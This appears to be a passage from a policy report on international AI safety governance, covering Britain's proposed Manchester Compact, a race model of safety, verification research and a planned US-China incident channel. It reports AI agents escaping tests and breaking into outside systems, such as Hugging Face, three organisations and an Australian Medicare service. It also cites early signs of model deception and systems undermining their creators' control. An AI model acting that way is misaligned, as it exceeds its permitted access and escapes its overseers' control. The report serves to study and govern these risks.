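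She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. She also asked them to put defenders first when a model is good at attacking computer systems, and to keep a human at the point of decision as systems become more autonomous.

The first request matters most for open-weight models, where Chinese companies lead. If researchers find a dangerous ability in a chatbot that runs on its maker's own computers, the maker can change it for everyone at once. Lin explains that people who have already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version after a fix. Metreweli called release "a one-way door". A hotline could help officials find out quickly what had happened and who was affected, though it could not undo a release.

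Metreweli did not announce an agreement or a timetable. The speech still has some importance, because serving intelligence chiefs rarely ask in public for cooperation with a country their service spies on. Her support also makes the idea harder to dismiss as naive. But a government could learn from an incident report where the other country's system is weak, and Chinese officials may wonder what else MI6 would do with that information. British officials would probably have the same worry about China's intelligence services. It would be less alarming to put the British end of the line in the Foreign Office, which co-chaired the May dialogue.

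### Burnham's four principles

Andy Burnham, who was prime minister by September 2026, wants a wider agreement. *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported that month that Burnham wanted governments, not technology companies, to take the biggest decisions about AI. Burnham gave the details on 30 November to the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees.

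Two events had made the subject more urgent. On 27 November attackers had hit the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and Burnham said they had used AI tools. He had also just received a letter from AISI, and the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) prints the passages he read out. In them, AISI said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It thought that on the current course "capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this.

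Burnham's proposed agreement is called the Manchester Compact, after the city where the G20 leaders will meet. The government's own text, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), gives it four "guardrails":

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers are open about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
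- **Verification.** Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the laboratories.
- **Benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where the United States hands the presidency to Britain. Britain will host the next summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Britain therefore has a little under a year between the summits to turn its four-sentence plan into an agreement that governments can sign.

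The government has not yet said what counts as an incident, which models the compact would cover, or what would happen to a country that ignored it. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation.

Burnham's third guardrail, on verification, leaves open how much an evaluator can publish. In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Lin reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but that the company can make it withhold some kinds of information, such as details of a model's architecture. At the hearing, the Labour MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report. An arrangement like this would satisfy the guardrail as worded, but readers outside the company still could not see why the evaluator had reached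 its conclusions.

Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories had told him governments needed to intervene (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). This is encouraging, but a company may favour intervention in general and still resist disclosing what it regards as a trade secret. An agreement would need a rule on what developers may withhold, and someone other than the developer to apply it.

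### American reservations and Chinese interests

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have responded publicly to the compact in detail. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, says Britain must reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, on a very tight timetable and with disagreements inside the government.

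The American reservations probably concern the agreement's form more than its content. The White House Accord of September 2026 already calls for outside evaluators, and the president's task force has told companies to report incidents. An American official could accept most of the four guardrails as a description of what the six companies have promised. International oversight would be harder to accept. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Burnham appears to have noticed the problem. He told MPs he was borrowing the word "guardrails" from President Trump so that everyone would be "talking the same language".

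The G20 is a risky forum for an agreement that needs American support. It normally works by consensus, but in November 2025 the Trump administration boycotted its Johannesburg summit, and the other members adopted a declaration over American objections. If the same thing happened at the Manchester summit, the agreement would not include the government with authority over most of the companies it was meant to cover.

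China would find the first guardrail easy to accept, since its own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control. The fourth would be harder for it to accept. Burnham told MPs that it meant concentrating models "in the hands of good actors" and not making them available to bad ones. A company that sells access through its own servers can try to do this by closing suspicious users' accounts, but one that publishes its weights cannot, because it does not know who has them. In August 2026 Alibaba said that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, as Lin reports. A strict version of the fourth guardrail would therefore mainly affect Chinese companies, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that this was the purpose.

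The third guardrail has the opposite effect, at least if the experts work inside the laboratories. Anyone can already examine a published Chinese model, but the most capable American models are often unreleased, so inspection would reveal more about them. The two sides may be able to strike a bargain in which American companies accept more inspection and Chinese companies accept testing before they publish weights. Each side would give up something it values, which makes the bargain fair but difficult to win support for in either capital.

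China may also prefer to focus on the UN and its own new organisation in Shanghai. But it endorsed AI principles at the G20 in 2019 and signed the Bletchley Declaration, and it would lose little by signing another general text in Manchester.

ENIKOS describes the British plan as a "coalition of the willing". A coalition without the American and Chinese governments would be a much weaker fallback in AI than in most fields. Countries that together buy a great deal of AI could agree to require common tests before sale, and companies might comply to keep the market. But these countries would have no way to see frontier models that were never put on sale. Krasodomski of the London think tank Chatham House also thinks the effort needs both the United States and China.

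### Whether Britain can mediate

Burnham has described Britain's role in two rather different ways. In September he presented it as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In November he told MPs that Britain was moving into a "convening role" and had no monopoly on wisdom. Britain convened both powers at Bletchley, but a broker also has to carry proposals between them, and each must believe that the broker is not working for the other.

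Britain's main qualification as a mediator is AISI. The Russian state agency Sputnik, citing *The Economist*, reports that Britain wants to base its mediation on the institute's research, and that Burnham admits it will not be easy to design controls that both powers accept (Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026)). Few governments have staff who can test a frontier model well, and a proposal from people who do this every week is more likely to work. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the announcement does not exclude China.

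The institute may look less neutral to Beijing. It tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart but no Chinese partner, and it belongs to an international network of testing bodies that China has not joined. It can examine unreleased American models only because the companies let it. It is also small. Metreweli says AISI receives 0.004 percent of global AI spending (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). The November budget added £500 million, shared among purposes that include frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

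The British government has other ties to the American companies. In the days around his announcement, Burnham spoke to the chief executive of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind, and planned to call the head of OpenAI. DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it. The government mentions no conversation with a Chinese developer.

Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare the Bletchley summit and later advised the prime minister on AI, has taken a senior role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her complaint concerns public money rather than diplomacy, but a Chinese official could use it to question Britain's independence.

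In her letter, written after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Onwurah asked ministers what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Britain has put off its own AI law, so under the compact it would be asking other countries to accept duties that it does not clearly impose at home. In October it proposed a power to inspect AI companies. Passing that into law would help, although some governments may dislike how far the power reaches.

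Britain's intelligence ties with the United States are probably the greatest obstacle to its acting as a broker. It shares intelligence with the United States more closely than with almost any other country, and Metreweli said in Doha that MI6 works with American partners and with the AI laboratories. If British testers found a serious weakness in a Chinese model that hospitals and banks were using, Beijing would expect Washington to hear about it. If they found one in an unreleased American model, they would be unlikely to tell Beijing without American consent. China would have to assume that information passed through London went mostly to Washington. Chinese officials are already suspicious of Britain's motives, as their response in November to British warnings about hacking showed.

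The United States and China also need a go-between less than they did in 2023, because they have agreed to their own dialogue. Britain could be more useful in bringing in the other G20 members, whose hospitals and power grids would also suffer in an AI incident. It could also continue work on a draft agreement if relations between Washington and Beijing broke down again.

This suggests a smaller compact than the one Burnham has described. The G20 could agree on a common definition of a serious AI incident, and each government could name an office that others can reach at any hour. No country would have to open a model to inspectors, and China would not have to trust Britain to carry messages. Britain does not need to wait until November 2027, because the officials who met in Beijing in May could first set up the same arrangement between their two countries.

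## Which safety work rivals can share

Two governments can both want safe AI and still let their companies take shortcuts, because each fears that the other will get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this problem. In the model, even rivals who understand each other perfectly cut back on safety, whereas the ChinUK paper of 2020 attributed much of the mistrust between China and the West to misunderstanding.

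### Why a race lowers safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the winner's system matters. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.

Each team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival winning. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

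Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. It would then win, with an expected value of about s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

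The leader can hold at most s = D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.1, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's highest safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| 0.1 | 1 | None |

The leader in the middle row would lose if it tried to raise its safety to 0.6, because the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way is worth more to the follower than the 0.48 it could expect from letting the leader finish.

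Safety rises if the lead grows, if enmity falls, or if safety slows development less. If a given amount of safety slowed development only half as much, the follower would have to give up twice as much safety to overtake, so the leader could keep twice as much. This is a good argument for sharing safety research with a rival. But if the shared research also halved the lead, the two effects would cancel out.

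### What information and verification change

Openness about capabilities can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is random. For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 56 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. At an enmity of 1, the three figures are 50, 67 and 67 percent.

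Verifying safety is different from revealing capability. In a race with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so its expected payoff is 0.2 and the follower's is 0.1. If both promised full safety, those payoffs could rise to 1 and 0.5. But the follower could do even better by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.9 and winning, so the promise is worth making only if the leader would discover the cheating in time to respond.

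When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). Verification could address that worry, but it could do little at an enmity of 1, where the follower places no value on the leader's safe AI and so has no reason to sign an agreement.

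The model's greatest simplification is its single prize. Developers release new models every few weeks, and a follower's model can do harm too. Developers can also learn from one another's accidents, and customers may prefer a reliable product, so safety does not always slow development. Armstrong and colleagues note that the model could also include uncertain information, different levels of enmity between teams, or a race that unfolds over time. The model is useful for seeing which changes would help, but not for estimating the risk, because nobody knows D or e for the United States and China, and China's lag of about three months cannot be converted into either.

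It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, which seems roughly right for loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent system, so joint safety research might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail.

### Four questions about a joint project

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

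AI safety work is often harder to separate from the rest of the technology. Bucknall and colleagues therefore ask four questions about any joint project:

- Would it speed up dangerous AI capabilities in general?
- Would it help the rival more than oneself? (In the race model, this would shrink D.)
- Would it expose secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid?
- Would it give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

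They apply these questions to four kinds of work:

| | Speeds up capabilities | Favours the rival | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely | Little, if they only confirm what both sides already know | Possibly, if inspectors see chips and security systems | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Very little | Avoidable, if they leave out national security | Not directly, but a country may push rules that suit its own companies |
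| Evaluations | Only indirectly, if developers chase high scores | Yes, if partners share ways to get the most out of a model | Yes, for tests of hacking or weapons | Little for a shared set of questions, more for joint testing |
| Infrastructure | Possibly, because the tools have many uses | Not much, because every partner has it | Only if it builds on sensitive national systems | Yes, through misuse or tampering |

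Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and protocols are easier to share than evaluations and infrastructure, though they do not rule out sharing the other two.

Protocols include safety frameworks for companies, a common definition of an AI incident, and standards for protecting model weights. They carry little risk because both sides already know most of what they contain. For the same reason, they may change little unless a government or company has to follow them.

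Evaluations are harder to share because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model, and a developer can use the same techniques. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. Tests for false or biased content are much safer to share, as is work on making tests reliable, such as checking whether a model's training data included the test questions.

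The risk of sharing infrastructure depends heavily on what is shared. Britain's AISI and a Singaporean foundation have each published software for running tests, and sharing it exposes very little. A jointly owned computing centre, modelled on the CERN physics laboratory, would be much riskier because a partner could use it to train a harmful system.

Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave out the benefits of each kind of work, so the safest project on their list may not be the most useful. None of them works at a Chinese institution, and a Chinese researcher might well add a fifth question about what happens to the people involved. Xiao writes that scientists need to be able to join such discussions without worrying that doing so will make future travel or exchanges harder.

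### How countries could verify an AI agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union worked out how to verify limits on nuclear tests partly by experimenting together. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The Open Skies Treaty later let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI inspector would similarly have to confirm a particular claim without learning much else.

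One such claim is how many chips a data centre has. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand of them could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, about two and a half times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates could rule out a larger training run without seeing the model. But the inspector would still have to know that the country had no other, hidden chips, and what the declared ones were used for.

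Researchers are working on both problems. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements, one of which lists as many as a hundred measures, including visual and infrared satellite surveillance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to record what goes into and comes out of a cluster of AI chips. It doesn't require a processor that both countries trust, which helps because either might suspect the other of tampering with it. The records would be only raw evidence of how the cluster was used, so inspectors would still need to check that they were correct and that the work was allowed.

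*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on, such as meters on chips and mathematical proofs that a company followed the rules when training a model. Limits on research would probably be even harder to check than limits on large data centres, because a small team can develop a new idea on a few machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that published work on verification could show people how to evade it.

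Even so, verification seems the best subject for joint research. Each country is more likely to trust a tool it helped to design. Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden flaws by developing the tools openly and paying people who find weaknesses. The work also takes years, so countries that wait for an agreement before starting would have no way to check compliance. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, calls for scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to treat verifiable safety as a common project, with independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. This proposal is not Chinese policy, but it is close to what many Western researchers want.

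Countries could also verify that each is doing its share of safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in capability research between a leader and a follower. The less time the follower would need to catch up, the harder the pause is to sustain. In the paper's main example, cooperation remains worthwhile until about month 19, or until about month 25 if the follower also has to match the leader's safety research. That requirement also lowers the chance of a global catastrophe after a full 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

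The exact figures depend on the model's inputs and deserve little weight. The result also assumes that safety research does not speed up capabilities. Some past safety work, such as training models on people's judgements, did speed them up, so the two countries would have to choose the research carefully.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for topics on which China and the United States already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers describing new models. Researchers fluent in both languages picked out 430 passages and labelled each by the risk or type of governance it discussed. Two of them independently judged how far the countries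 agreed on each topic and settled any differences by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
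| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilot projects |

Agreement is strongest on fairly uncontroversial subjects. China and the United States used similar terms for dangerous capabilities but assessed different things. American documents focused on whether a model would make it easier to build a biological or chemical weapon than it already is with the internet. A Chinese benchmark treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a poison and still help a skilled chemist who asked about each step separately.

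These results are already dated, and the two samples differ in makeup. Nearly half of the Chinese documents came from companies, compared with three of the 14 American ones. Most of the American passages came from government documents, especially President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect American interest in standards and national security to continue, and events have largely supported them. Trump's June 2026 order provides for a review of frontier models, and the Chinese regulator has since flagged loss of control and biological risks, so the overlap on dangerous capabilities has probably grown.

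Another shared concern may have weakened. Both countries' documents wanted to protect model weights from theft, but China's best-known developers now publish theirs.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test for capabilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals. By the four-part test, this is among the riskiest work to share. The two recommendations are compatible if the governments agree on which dangers to test for and which results would be unacceptable, but keep the test questions to themselves. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest leaving ordinary product safety to standards bodies, and labels for AI-generated content to an industry group that could work with Chinese companies.

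More recent work proposes agendas instead of comparing documents. Xiao thinks preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals is the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The governments could list kinds of critical infrastructure that are off limits and kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack that neither will carry out, without revealing how they attack or defend anything. Xiao considers the effects of AI on children, jobs and education even less politically sensitive. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes into more detail on verification. It suggests recording who assessed a model, what they tested and which risks remain. It also suggests reviewing major updates and retesting after a developer corrects a problem.

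### What the expert dialogues agreed

The best-known dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose regular participants include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In its first statement, in 2023, IDAIS called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety (*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024).

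The group met in Beijing in March 2024 and drew "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports that these bar a system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, taking actions that unduly increase its own power, or substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction. That September the group met in Venice to discuss enforcement and produced the three proposals that Singer urged Britain to take to Beijing.

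The group's Shanghai statement of July 2025 was more urgent. According to Concordia AI, it said that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. It called for safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and investment in systems that are safe by design. The signatories included former vice minister Fu Ying, State Council adviser Xue Lan, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun.

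The Singapore Consensus covers more technical ground. After a meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) set out the research priorities of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors, who took part as individuals, included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as Britain's AISI and the EU's AI Office. Their priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that it is hard to train back in. The 2026 edition also gives much more attention to preparing society for misuse that developers fail to prevent.

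*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It is a little more optimistic about sharing than the four-part test. It cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of cooperation on verification, standards and "certain" risk evaluations, although they judged evaluations harder to share.

Governments are more closely involved in the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but independent experts controlled the content. The report summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that there was now evidence for several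 dangers that had been only theoretical, including early signs of deception.

### Whether the dialogues produce more than statements

Some of the requests have had little effect. No leading developer is known to have promised a third of its research budget to safety. The red lines did not prevent the accidents of summer 2026. Besides OpenAI's agents, models from Anthropic, Google and Moonshot acted outside the limits of their tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's models compromised three organisations.

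The best evidence that IDAIS influenced practice comes from the Shanghai AI Lab. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines and early warning signs for biological and chemical dangers, deception, self-replication and other threats. The lab then used it to evaluate 18 leading models. The IDAIS scientists had identified several of these dangers in Beijing in March 2024, and some of the lab's researchers signed the Shanghai statement. But Western developers had already published similar frameworks, so the lab might have written much the same document without IDAIS.

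Xiao treats the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society) as a possible agenda for the US-China talks. This gives the two sides a common list to work from, though neither government has said it will use it.

Access to officials is harder to count as an outcome. During his 2025 visit to China, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has signed several IDAIS statements, discussed AI safety with Chen Jining, one of the 24 members of the Party's Politburo. The official accounts do not specify which risks they discussed. Many other meetings are private. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), for example, describes a session on testing and critical infrastructure. Such meetings could be influencing policy without leaving public evidence, but that possibility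 is not a good reason to assume they are.

Critics who say the dialogues produce only statements are therefore mostly right about results so far, but they undervalue the statements. The statements showed that senior Chinese scientists and former officials would publicly support limits on AI, which many people in the West had doubted. They also give governments wording to use if an accident makes an agreement urgent.

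Joint testing would be better evidence of progress, but it is difficult even between companies in the same country. According to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 but only "nearly agreed" to do so again in 2026. The Shanghai AI Lab and Britain's AISI could start with something easier. They could both run the same published test of a harmless ability on the same open-weight model, then compare results to find where their methods differ.

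Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Better research alone would therefore not be enough. Scientists can share these methods across borders fairly easily, but only governments and companies can reduce the pressure on developers to skip them.

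## The US-China channel and the limits it sets

The American and Chinese governments have the most power to reduce this pressure, but so far they have agreed only to warn each other when an AI system causes a serious incident. They have not published how the warnings would work.

### From Geneva to Washington

The first official talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, ended without a joint statement. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch" because Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship,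 as climate talks had once done, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. A meeting with little technical detail could therefore satisfy the Chinese even if it disappointed the Americans.

Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments announced the agreement, which makes it their firmest commitment to each other on AI. It is not a treaty, and it covers only the decision to fire, not the use of AI in the sensors, communications and target lists that inform that decision. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who considers the agreement an important point of convergence but sees signs that both countries are integrating AI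 more deeply into nuclear-related systems.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed only to hold talks on AI, Xinhua reported. The talks resumed in New York on 20 September, during Bessent and He Lifeng's eighth round of trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry called the AI discussion there the first under the trade process, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed the system of incident warnings at that meeting.

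China and the US agreed to the proposal during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

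### Whether the November round took place

There seems to be no public report that the November round took place. On 8 October a journalist asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department responsible, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). The governments had still not announced a date by 17 November, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

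Bessent had raised expectations a week earlier. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct line for serious incidents. He expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November to advance this work.

The meeting lasted about an hour. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That account mentions neither a dialogue round nor progress on the incident channel. The next day Bessent described a new understanding on military AI, but reports of his remarks do not mention a dialogue round either.

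Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of the new US-China Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November. The two governments would probably have publicised an AI dialogue too. Officials may have met privately, or the presidents may have treated Shenzhen as the November round, but nobody has published a result. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

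### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and get into the computers of a Chinese electricity company. A working channel would take the two governments through six steps.

| Step | What would have to happen | What the governments have settled in public |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer notices the escape and tells Washington | Nothing between the two countries; domestic rules apply |
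| Classification | American officials decide whether it is serious enough to report | No threshold and no scale of severity |
| Contact | An American office reaches a Chinese one at any hour | A direct channel, but no named offices or staff |
| Message | Washington explains what the agents did and whether anyone ordered it | No format; Bessent expects notice to be swift |
| Verification | Chinese officials compare the message with their own evidence | Nothing |
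| Response | The developer stops the agents, the electricity company protects its systems, and Beijing holds off retaliation | Nothing |

Detection is harder with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. The usual model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States set up in 1987 under an agreement with the Soviet Union. Its staff exchange short, formatted messages with Moscow around the clock, mostly about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that these messages concern weapons the governments own, whereas private companies hold most of the information about frontier AI. Some of the breaches of summer 2026 became known only when companies reported them, in a few cases months later.

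Domestic law fills this gap unevenly. California's incident reports, due in as little as 24 hours, go to the state, not the federal government. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the White House task force's instruction to report. China requires victims to report faster. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure there have had one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. In the example, the Chinese government might well learn of the break-in from the electricity company before the US government learned of it from the developer.

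Al-Sayed worries that a line between governments would also let companies escape blame for failures they are responsible for. This is a good reason to add domestic reporting duties, though even without them the line would be useful whenever a company chose to report a failure.

A recent incident shows why the threshold matters. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, a threshold based on damage might not have required a warning, while one based on loss of control would have. The simplest useful rule might be to report any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other country's systems, whatever the damage. Officials could apply it quickly, and it would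 cover the accidents that look most like attacks.

In proposals that Baptista and Chen describe, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai suggests using the message to explain whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last category may be the most valuable, because a government often does not know at first what happened, and the other side may not be willing to wait until it does.

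Verification is probably the hardest step, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. The sender could reduce this doubt without revealing anything about the model by listing the internet addresses the agents had used and when the developer would shut them down. Chinese engineers could then check whether the intrusion came from those addresses and stopped at that time. This would not prove that the agents had acted without orders, but it would make the account more credible and help the victim remove the agents.

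The response could affect far more than one company. An automated attack might leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival was responsible. Al-Sayed also notes that ordinary and nuclear military command systems are partly connected, and that American policy since 2022 has left open a nuclear response to some severe non-nuclear attacks.

### The record of earlier crisis lines

The hotline between Washington and Moscow helped at least once in a situation much like those an AI channel is meant for. During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate, and asked it to inform the relevant parties. Moscow passed the message to Egypt. The two superpowers didn't trust each other, but both understood the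 danger of someone misreading the flight.

A line works less well when the two sides disagree about who is responsible. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk centres for cyber incidents as well. Three years later the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow received the warning but denied interfering, and the exchange did not settle the dispute.

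China's record on answering crisis calls is worse. Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin opened a direct line in 1998. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade the following year, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as Lim and Kok recount, and Jiang did not take Clinton's call for nearly a week. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

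Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes this to how Beijing makes decisions. Junior officers have little freedom to act, and nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. If Freeman is right, improving the phone line would not help much.

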